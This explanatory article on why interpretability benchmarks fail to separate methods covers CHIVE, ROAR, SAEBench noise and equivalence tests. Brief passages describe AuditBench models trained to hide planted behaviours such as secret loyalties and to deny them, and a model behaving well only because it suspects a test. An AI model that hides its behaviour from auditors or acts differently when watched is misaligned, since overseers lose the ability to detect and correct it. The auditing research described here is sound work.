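# When an interpretability benchmark cannot tell methods apart: negative results and how to diagnose them

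## What an interpretability benchmark measures and how it can fail to separate methods

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The network's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Training, not the network's designers, determines what these numbers represent. Researchers have developed many methods to explain why a network behaves as it does. Some read or change activations, and others trace how an output depends on an input. An interpretability benchmark scores several of these methods on the same test so that researchers can see which explains a model better.

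An interpretability benchmark separates methods when methods of different quality get scores that differ by more than the measurement noise. In many published results, the scores tie instead. A tie shows only that the benchmark, as it was run, did not tell the methods apart, and they may still differ in quality. Finding out why they tied requires knowing what goes into a score.

### The parts of a benchmark run

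A typical benchmark run has six parts: a test model, a task with a known answer, a method that reads the model, a reader that uses the method's output, a metric and a baseline. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which each part is easy to identify. Its test models are copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, further trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Under one rule, the model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, and the other seven input fields make no difference. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism (how closely such models resemble ordinary ones is a separate problem).

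The task is to predict the test model's decisions on new inputs. A reader made of two language models gets ten inputs, the test model's decisions on them, and the output of one interpretability method on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 further inputs. The metric is the share of those 90 predictions that match the test model's decisions. For the baseline, Zhong and colleagues run the same reader on the same ten examples without any method output, so a gain over the baseline measures what the method added. A second metric compares the fields in the inferred rule with the fields in the true one. The two metrics can give different results because a reader can identify the right fields and still get the thresholds wrong.

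The reader can have much more freedom than this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit to it. The reader is an investigator agent, a language model that chats with the test model and decides when to use the tool it is given. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The baseline, the same agent with only ordinary chat, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. A tool's score therefore depends on what the tool finds, on whether the agent uses it and interprets the result correctly, and on the judge. At the other extreme, some benchmarks have no separate reader and compute a score directly from the activations.

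### The methods

Six methods recur in the studies of tied benchmarks.

Gradient attribution gives each part of the input a score for how strongly a small change in it would change the output. The calculation is a derivative, which the software used to train neural networks can already compute. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that these scores show which inputs matter for a prediction but not how the model processes them.

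A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The simplest kind computes *Wh + b*, where *h* is the activation, *W* is a matrix of learned weights and *b* is a constant. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information.

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final activation by a fixed matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from a middle layer, which gives a rough view of the model's prediction at that point.

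A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It first computes a long list of values, *z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)*, where *x* is the activation and *σ* sets most entries to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as *W_dec z + b_dec*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many entries at once. Each entry of *z* is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or a medical topic. A language model often writes a short description of each latent from examples of text that activate it.

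Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. In one common version, researchers record activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, take the difference, and add it to the activations as the model generates text. If the output becomes more candid, that difference has some causal connection with honesty.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, after its second layer, and scale each one to match the size of the activation already there. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. On models that give hints about a secret word but never say it, their oracle named the word 21% of the time, against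 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. However, an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. This makes oracles harder to evaluate, because such answers may look as good as those of an oracle that reports on the model's internal state.

### Three kinds of tie

A method can be level with another method, with a baseline, or with a negative control, and the three results call for different follow-up.

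Two methods tie when their scores on the same test differ by no more than the noise. A method can also tie with a baseline, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?*. They tested explanations indirectly because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. A language model read a transcript of another model's conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Predictors that could also consult SAEs, an activation oracle or a third activation-reading tool did no better than a predictor with the transcript alone.

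A negative control is a case built to contain nothing worth finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish, includes a small one. A probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights still sorted film-review sentences by sentiment with non-trivial accuracy. If a probe on a trained model scored no higher, its score would not distinguish it from this control.

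The invented scores below compare three imaginary benchmarks. In each, a reader uses a method's output to decide which of two input fields a model relies on, so guessing scores 50%. The baseline reader sees only the model's answers. The negative control runs method A on a copy of the model with random weights and marks the results against the correct answers for the real model. Gaps under 3 points are within the noise.

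| Benchmark | Method A | Method B | Baseline | Negative control | What ties | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74 | 73 | 60 | 50 | A and B | Metric, methods |
| Q | 74 | 66 | 73 | 50 | A and the baseline | Task, scoring pipeline |
| R | 74 | 66 | 60 | 73 | A and the control | Metric, method A |

Method A scores 74 in every row. In benchmark P, both methods clearly beat the baseline and the control, so the task leaves room for a method to help and the metric captures at least part of what the methods find. Either A and B detect the same signal, or the metric is too coarse to show that one detects more. In benchmark Q, the model's answers alone reveal almost everything that A reveals. The task is the first thing to suspect, although A's output may contain further evidence that the reader failed to use. In benchmark R, A scores just as well on a network that has learned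 nothing, so its score of 74 is not evidence about what the real model learned. Perhaps the correct field tends to come first in the text, and A tends to pick whatever comes first.

Method A and the control can also tie at the bottom of the scale, with both scoring near 50. This result is harder to interpret because method A may have found nothing, or it may have found something the metric does not detect. Telling these possibilities apart requires a positive control, a case known to deserve a high score.

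### The suspects

Behind any tie there are five places where the fault may lie:

- the metric, which may be too noisy, or may track something other than the quality of the explanation;
- the scoring pipeline, meaning every step between the method's output and the final number, where a reader may ignore or misread good evidence and a judge may mark a right answer wrong;
- the task, which may be too easy, too hard, or solvable without looking inside the model;
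- the test model, whose planted behaviour may be unusually easy or unusually hard for some methods to detect;
- the methods themselves, which may be equally informative or equally empty.

When methods get the same score on a benchmark, the score alone is not enough to determine why. For a method to score well, the model has to contain the evidence, the method has to extract it, the reader has to use it, and the metric has to reward the result. A failure at any of these steps can give different methods the same score. Suppose an SAE and a logit lens both leave an investigator agent at its baseline success rate. This could happen because neither tool found anything, because both found the answer and the agent overlooked it, or because the agent could already get the answer by asking the model. Narrowing down the cause takes further measurements that change one step and hold the rest fixed.

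A sixth possibility is that nothing is broken, and the methods tie because several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. *Dead Salmons* calls this non-identifiability and lists it with three other statistical kinds of interpretability failure: estimation error (results that vary with the random seed or the sample), misspecification (no explanation of the permitted form fits well), and a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. Large networks often have redundant pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, so two methods can return different pathways and both be right about the behaviour. A sound metric would then score them alike. The remedy is to ask a richer set of questions about the model, because scoring the same questions more precisely would not separate the methods.

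### Why the metrics are proxies

Ordinary AI benchmarks also have trouble separating systems. Barez and colleagues point out that a test stops distinguishing between models once they reach its ceiling. But a mathematics test has an answer key, so its users don't doubt that a right answer deserves a mark, and they can write harder questions when they see scores bunch near 100%.

Most interpretability benchmarks have no known correct answers to score against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) points out that nobody knows the "true features" of a language model, so nobody can check directly how many of them a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found. Researchers instead use proxies, which are measurable quantities that should rise and fall with quality. One proxy in SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs, is how accurately a handful of latents can classify text by language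 or by the profession it mentions. Such a proxy may track quality well or poorly, and the scores alone don't show which. Similar scores could therefore mean that the SAEs are similar or that the proxy is insensitive to their differences.

The same problem arises for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out particular tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that if they knew the true circuit, they could count how much of it each method recovers. For realistic networks they don't know it, so they measure how much of the model's behaviour survives when they overwrite everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from a different input. As a check, they also trained one model to contain a known circuit. Planting a known answer, as Zhong and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues also do, removes the need for a proxy, but results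 on planted models may not carry over to other models.

Explainability research has also put less work into defining its goals than into proposing new methods, and a metric can hardly be a good proxy for a goal that its users have not defined. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, about 17% proposed a new metric, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, because the researchers agreed with the language model on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. In their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty.

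### An early case: ROAR

The problem predates current work on language models. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested 18 ways of estimating which pixels matter to an image classifier, and noted that estimates are needed only because the right answer is unknown. Its benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks out the pixels that a method ranks highest, in both training and test images, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Without retraining, a classifier may fail on blanked images simply because it has never seen any. With 90% of pixels blanked at random, accuracy on the ImageNet collection fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. The negative controls were a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the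 classifier. Three widely used methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than the random ranking on all three image collections, at every fraction of pixels removed. With 90% of pixels removed, the best and worst of these three were only 3.62 to 5.17 percentage points apart, depending on the collection. Two variants that combine attributions from many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

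Those two successes show that ROAR can separate some methods, so the metric is unlikely to be wholly insensitive, but they do not rule out other flaws. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) later showed that the shape of the blanked region can reveal what the image contains, so a retrained classifier may recover the class from the outline of the pixels that a good method removed. Hooker and colleagues interpreted the bunched scores mainly as a finding about the methods. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted the ROAR paper, instead interpreted them as a failure of the benchmark and asked for a diagnosis in comments that the conference published (NeurIPS, 2019).

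## How papers report methods that a benchmark cannot separate

Researchers could not tell from the ROAR scores alone whether the methods or the benchmark had failed. The usefulness of a negative result therefore depends on the other measurements reported with it. The study in which tools for reading activations did no better than a transcript is a good case to examine because the researchers looked for the cause of the tie and published most of what they found.

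### The task and the tools in CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues' system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations with a model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when they were changed to a and b.

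Each experiment yields a claim that a certain edit changes a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues leave out claims in between, so the labels rarely depend on sampling noise. They also filter out claims with vague mechanisms, edits that change several things at once, and effects that do not reproduce. The final set has 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

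The predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, gives the probability that a claim is true. The baseline predictor sees only the transcript and the claim. The others can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which answers the predictor's question about a chosen stretch of the transcript;
- a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a model trained to describe an activation in free text, which covers up to 32 token positions per call;
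- an SAE, which returns the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 positions, with a written description of each.

All three methods had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. The predictor's calls are read-only because a predictor that could edit the prompt or change the activations could run something close to the experiment that produced the answer. This restriction means CHIVE cannot test steering.

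### The scores and the variations

The main metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma evaluation with models from OpenAI and Google to check that the result did not depend on one predictor.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With SAE | With activation oracle | With NLA |
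|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool raised any predictor's score, and two markedly lowered Gemini's. Karvonen and colleagues then varied the settings for Opus, allowing 2, 5 or 10 calls per claim and 16, 32 or 64 positions per call. The differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004. Karvonen and colleagues report that every 95% interval included zero, but their table of differences omits the intervals' end points. For the NLA at the default setting, the table gives a difference of −0.012, but the main scores imply −0.006, so differences of this size probably mean little.

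No tool helped on Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. On short transcripts, giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues rewrote the prompts by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but neither effort produced a gain.

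### Why the tools did not help

A predictor that ignored its tools would also tie with the baseline. In their post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues describe a case, randomNum, where the predictor did use a tool's output. The NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause of the error. Across the Gemma claims, each tool changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer in 8% to 16% of cases, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true.

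These changes mostly cancelled out in overall accuracy. With the NLA, more than four in five of them were towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, and accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. By these rounded figures, the predictor changed about 13% of its answers, but its overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

The tool outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Opus, acting as a judge, found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The figure was only 1.2% even when the judge read the NLA's description of every token, so poor choice of positions does not explain the result. A second judge found at least one weaker clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the clues carried some signal. However, adding them to the transcript-only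 prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001, which suggests that they repeated what the predictor could already read.

In an example from an earlier run, the NLA's descriptions made a prediction worse. When asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore lowered its probability, from 0.56 to 0.32, that changing the default would make a difference, but the change did make a difference.

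A reader of the forum copy of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026) asked whether the tools' main problem was suggesting wrong causes or missing the right one. The drift towards "no effect" suggests it was missing the right one, since a predictor may predict no effect when the tool's output contains no sign of a cause. This is an inference, because nobody has counted the two kinds of error.

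### Which suspects remain

The metric is unlikely to be the whole problem, because it showed Gemini's losses as well as substantial gains when Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE data to predict their own behaviour. But they acknowledge that the highest achievable score is unknown, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. A positive control could reduce this uncertainty by giving the predictor a correct statement of the cause and measuring how much its score rises.

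The checks also rule out much of the scoring pipeline as the cause of the negative result. Predictors read the outputs and acted on them, and neither more calls nor more positions helped. Still, Opus scored 0.808 with the same NLA that lowered Gemini's score to 0.654, so the choice of model reading the outputs clearly matters. Karvonen and colleagues leave open the possibility that better prompting or a better surrounding system could extract more from these tools.

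In this task, the transcript seems to contain most of what the tools reveal. But an overly easy test does not fully explain the result. When Karvonen and colleagues kept only the claims on which the baseline predictor was unsure, the predictor's AUROC on the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still added nothing.

The test models had no planted behaviours, so an unusual training recipe cannot have caused the tie. But planting may explain why the tools did better elsewhere. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In CHIVE, the cause of a behaviour is one of many features visible in the prompt.

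The remaining explanation is a limitation of the methods. Activations may not contain the causal link, in which case a method would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. Or they may contain it, but current tools fail to detect it. The CHIVE results fit both possibilities.

### Blaming the assumptions

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", using two established methods. They concluded that both methods rest on false assumptions.

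One method uses attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position at a given layer. Analysts often take a large weight from "Labradoodle" to "dog" as a sign that the model relates the two words. This assumes that the activation at a word's position still represents that word deep in the network. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that activations were much less similar to the original words by the middle layers. When they shuffled the word representations, added noise and swapped positions, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible.

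The other method, property inference, trains a regression to predict the properties people have listed for a word (for "dog", that it barks and is an animal) from the model's input representation of that word. Researchers take a good prediction as evidence that the model has encoded those properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the property lists with shuffled and random ones, which have no meaning to encode.

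| Property list (metric) | Real | Shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The shuffled lists scored between a third and two fifths as high as the real ones, although the paper says they reached nearly the same scores. This supports a weaker conclusion, that part of the score comes from the structure of the lists. A bigger problem for the method is that swapping each word's correct category for a random one lowered the McRae score only from 0.25 to 0.23. However, the other properties stayed intact, which limited how far the score could fall.

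Claiming that an assumption is false is a bigger claim than reporting that methods tied, because it casts doubt on every study that relies on the assumption. It requires a direct test of the assumption and evidence that the method gives equally convincing results when the assumption is false. The attention experiments provide both. The property experiments show a confound, and the conclusion depends partly on its size.

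### How much each wording claims

Authors can describe similar scores in several ways, and some descriptions need much more evidence than others.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "No uplift on this evaluation" | A comparison with a baseline on the same items, with an interval |
| "The tools are hard to use" | Attempts by competent users on realistic tasks, with the failures described |
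| "The tools do not help" | Ties on several tasks, including those where help was most likely, and a positive control |
| "The method's assumptions are false" | A direct test of the assumption, and a control that breaks it |
| "The metric is insufficient" | Cases of known and different quality that get the same score |

Karvonen and colleagues mostly use the narrowest wording. They call the evaluation a proxy in their post and conclude that it neither validates nor invalidates Anthropic's use of such tools to examine its models before release. One of them, Samuel Marks, calls CHIVE a fair test in a commentary added to the forum copy and considers the result evidence against the tools. But he thinks the case for interpretability is strongest for questions that behaviour alone can hardly answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

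Some researchers defend the tools as a way to come up with hypotheses, a use that CHIVE does not measure. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model misbehaved or how it planned. They gave two older Opus models a description of each behaviour without its cause. For every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new, but researchers who defend them this way now need to show that they do.

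*Current activation oracles are hard to use* states its negative result in moderate terms. The paper tests oracles on safety-related tasks, where a judge rated 49.4% of 77 answers vague or generic. In another test, the oracle received identical text from conversations where the model either had or lacked the information it needed, and gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle did detect a weak steering effect before it became visible in the model's text, so "oracles do not work" would have been too strong. Some of the positive results also rest on small margins, such as 66% against 47% on a 15-question test, a difference of about three questions.

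Saying "the metric is insufficient" attributes a tie to the benchmark rather than the methods, but a tie alone cannot establish this. Supporting the claim requires separate evidence that the methods differ, or a known good case and a known bad case that the metric fails to tell apart.

Claims of superiority have a similar problem. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one basic check, such as winning on most tasks. Oh suggests that reviewers ask whether a claim's wording matches the reported statistics, and the same question is useful for claims that methods do not differ.

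### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. A nonsignificant result may mean that the difference is zero or that the study was too small to detect it. With few enough test items, no difference between methods will be significant. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that data can never support the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero, but they can rule out effects large enough to matter.

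Papers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens cites a survey of a psychology journal in which about 38% of articles with non-significant results accepted the hypothesis of no effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

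An equivalence test starts with that number, the margin *m*. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a true difference of −*m* or lower and one to reject a true difference of +*m* or higher. If both succeed, the difference is smaller than the margin in either direction. With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −*m* and +*m*:

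*d* − 1.645 × SE > −*m* and *d* + 1.645 × SE < *m*

Here *d* is the observed difference and SE is its standard error.

The margin has to come from outside the data. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, use a 100 mm pain scale on which patients report feeling "slightly better" only after a change of 9 mm, so a smaller treatment effect hardly matters. Interpretability has no such threshold for AUROC. A researcher might instead ask how large a gain would make a tool worth running.

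### A worked example

Karvonen and colleagues report full intervals for another comparison in the same study. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and compared each with Opus, which read the same transcripts. Suppose the smallest difference in AUROC that would matter is 0.03. This margin is only illustrative, since a real test would fix it before anyone saw the results.

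For Qwen3-8B on the filtered claims, the difference is −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to +0.020. The interval is 0.041 wide, so the standard error is about 0.041 / (2 × 1.96) = 0.0105. The 90% interval is −0.001 ± 1.645 × 0.0105, or roughly −0.018 to +0.016. This lies inside ±0.03, so the two predictors are equivalent at that margin. The same calculation for the other three comparisons gives three different conclusions.

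| Trained model and claims | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval (approx.) | Verdict at ±0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, filtered | −0.001 | −0.021 to +0.020 | −0.018 to +0.016 | Equivalent |
| Qwen3.5-397B, filtered | +0.013 | −0.009 to +0.035 | −0.005 to +0.031 | Undetermined |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered | +0.015 | +0.002 to +0.027 | +0.005 to +0.025 | Different, but by too little to matter |
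| Qwen3.5-397B, unfiltered | +0.033 | +0.021 to +0.044 | +0.023 to +0.043 | Different, and not equivalent |

An ordinary report would list both of the first two rows as "no significant difference", but only the first is evidence of equivalence. The result also depends on the margin. The first row still passes at ±0.02, but no row passes at ±0.01.

The main question about an interpretability tool is whether its gain could be as large as the margin, so the upper test is enough. The largest gain in the CHIVE settings table was 0.004, for the SAE. If its interval were as wide as the one in the first row, the upper end would be about 0.021. The data would then rule out a gain of 0.03 but not one of 0.01. "Any gain is probably below 0.03" is more informative than "no uplift", and a reader can check it.

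### What a usable negative report contains

A paper that reports a tie should give the difference between the methods and the end points of its interval, both calculated from the differences on each item because the methods answer the same questions. It should also state the margin and when the researchers chose it. An interval over test items does not cover variation between random seeds, which takes repeated runs to measure.

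The smallest effect that a study can detect or rule out depends on how often the two methods disagree on individual items, which a small net difference can hide. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. Lakens's formula gives about 3,800, because it allows for the chance of failing either of the two tests needed to show equivalence. By the same formula, CHIVE's 1,294 claims appear just enough to show equivalence in accuracy within about 3 points, given that the NLA changed about 13% of answers. The true margin is probably wider, since up to four claims come from the same investigation and are not independent. Harms and Lakens warn against reporting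 only the effect that a study had the power to detect. That figure helps in planning a study, but the interval is needed to show which effects the data ruled out.

Controls show whether the measurement could have found a difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through a language model's specialised subnetworks. At its strictest margin, 5 of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent, and at a looser one all 10 were. The study also tested a different kind of router, which had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of these designs, and the 90% interval for that difference excluded zero. The measurement could therefore detect a difference of that size, which makes the equivalence results more credible.

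The report should list every variation tried, including those that changed nothing, so that readers can see which explanations the researchers tested. The CHIVE list of predictors, settings, prompts and target models does this well, because each entry rules out a specific objection.

Finally, the researchers should release each item, each method's answer and, for a tool, the text the reader saw. With these raw outputs, others can apply their own margin, count the disagreements and look for good evidence that the reader missed. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with such outputs for the tasks it relied on. Karvonen and colleagues released their code, models and datasets, including the claims that their filters removed.

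## How much of a score is noise, and does the score track the truth

Before blaming the methods for a tie, a researcher needs to know whether the metric could have separated them. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, tested its metrics in an audit published in May 2026. The audit measures each metric's noise by scoring one unchanged SAE several times. It then checks whether different SAEs get different scores, and whether scores rise with true quality on artificial data where the right answer is known. Each check can catch a fault that the others miss. For example, a metric that is an arbitrary function of the latents could give repeatable scores that differ between SAEs but are unrelated to quality.

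### The six metrics

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. Before it, most researchers compared SAEs by reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity (the average number of latents active at once). The audit covers six metrics of overall quality, one of which was added to the suite after publication. It leaves out metrics that diagnose one specific fault or need a chat model.

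Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text is in French, the software selects the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between the yes and no examples. It trains a probe on those latents alone and reports the probe's accuracy on new texts.

The later metric, sae-probes, works the same way but uses 113 tasks. It also tunes the probe's regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) for each task instead of fixing it in advance.

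Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off a few latents removes one concept and leaves another intact. In one task, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it relies partly on gender. The software then sets the *N* latents most closely tied to gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

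SCR = (*A*_ablated − *A*_biased) / (*A*_oracle − *A*_biased)

*A*_biased is the classifier's accuracy before this change, *A*_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and *A*_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these were 65%, 80% and 95%, the score would be 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) does not need a biased dataset. The software trains one probe for each class, such as dentist or attorney, and sets the *N* latents most relevant to one class to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy of that class's own probe minus the average drop for the other probes. A high score means that different latents represent different classes. (The formula in the SAEBench paper has the sign reversed, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) prints it correctly.)

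The automated interpretation score tests the descriptions that a language model writes for latents. A judge model receives a latent's description and 14 further passages, of which 4 activate the latent and 10 are chosen at random. It then predicts which passages activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

RAVEL tests whether changing latents can edit one fact without disturbing related ones. The software copies selected latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and then prompts the model about Paris. Ideally, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The cause score measures how often the intended change happens, and the isolation score measures how well other facts are preserved. The disentangle score averages the two.

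### Noise on an unchanged SAE

Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on a published SAE with about 65,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE never changed, so any spread in its scores is reseed noise. In the table below, *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, and the last column gives the smallest reliable gap between two SAEs scored once each.

| Metric | Mean | *s* | *s* / mean | Minimum reliable difference |
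|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

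TPP at *N* = 10 is the extreme case. Its minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse than the one tested.

RAVEL's disentangle score has low noise partly because it is an average. Its two components each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the measured value is 0.001. The two must therefore move in opposite directions from seed to seed, so a run with more successful edits also has more side effects. The cause score alone is much noisier than the disentangle score because it lacks this cancellation.

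Some of the noise in the automated interpretation score comes from the software sampling different latents in each run. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on this SAE, but it stayed at 0.003 on a smaller SAE from the same family.

Karvonen and colleagues required every metric in the suite to be deterministic. Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable, but the score is still a single draw from the range of scores that different seeds would produce. Another seed might have reversed a close comparison.

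### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If reseeding gives each score a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the scores has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, a 95% test would require a gap of 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ.

But σ is not known exactly, because the estimate *s* comes from only five runs. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6*s* to 2.9*s*. The test therefore uses the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

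minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × *s* × √2 ≈ 3.93*s*

For sae-probes at *k* = 5, this gives 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 between two SAEs is not evidence that one is better. For SCR at *N* = 500, it gives 3.93 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086, about a quarter of the average score.

Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. With *S* runs per SAE, the formula becomes *t* × *s* × √(2/*S*), where *t* now has 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom:

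| Runs per SAE | *t* | Threshold | For SCR, *N* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.776 | 3.93*s* | 0.086 |
| 3 | 2.776 | 2.27*s* | 0.050 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 1.46*s* | 0.032 |

The audit's text gives 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five. By the audit's own formula, both figures are too small by a factor of √2, as if someone had divided by √*S* and left out the 2. A researcher who used them would find a "reliable" difference between two identical SAEs about 12% to 14% of the time, instead of 5%.

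The threshold limits false alarms but does not ensure that a test will detect real differences. If the true gap between two SAEs equals the threshold, the measured gap will fall below it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap from single runs, it has to be about 5.1*s*, which is 0.01 for sae-probes at *k* = 5 and 0.11 for SCR at *N* = 500. A tie on SCR at that setting is therefore only weak evidence against a difference smaller than about 0.1.

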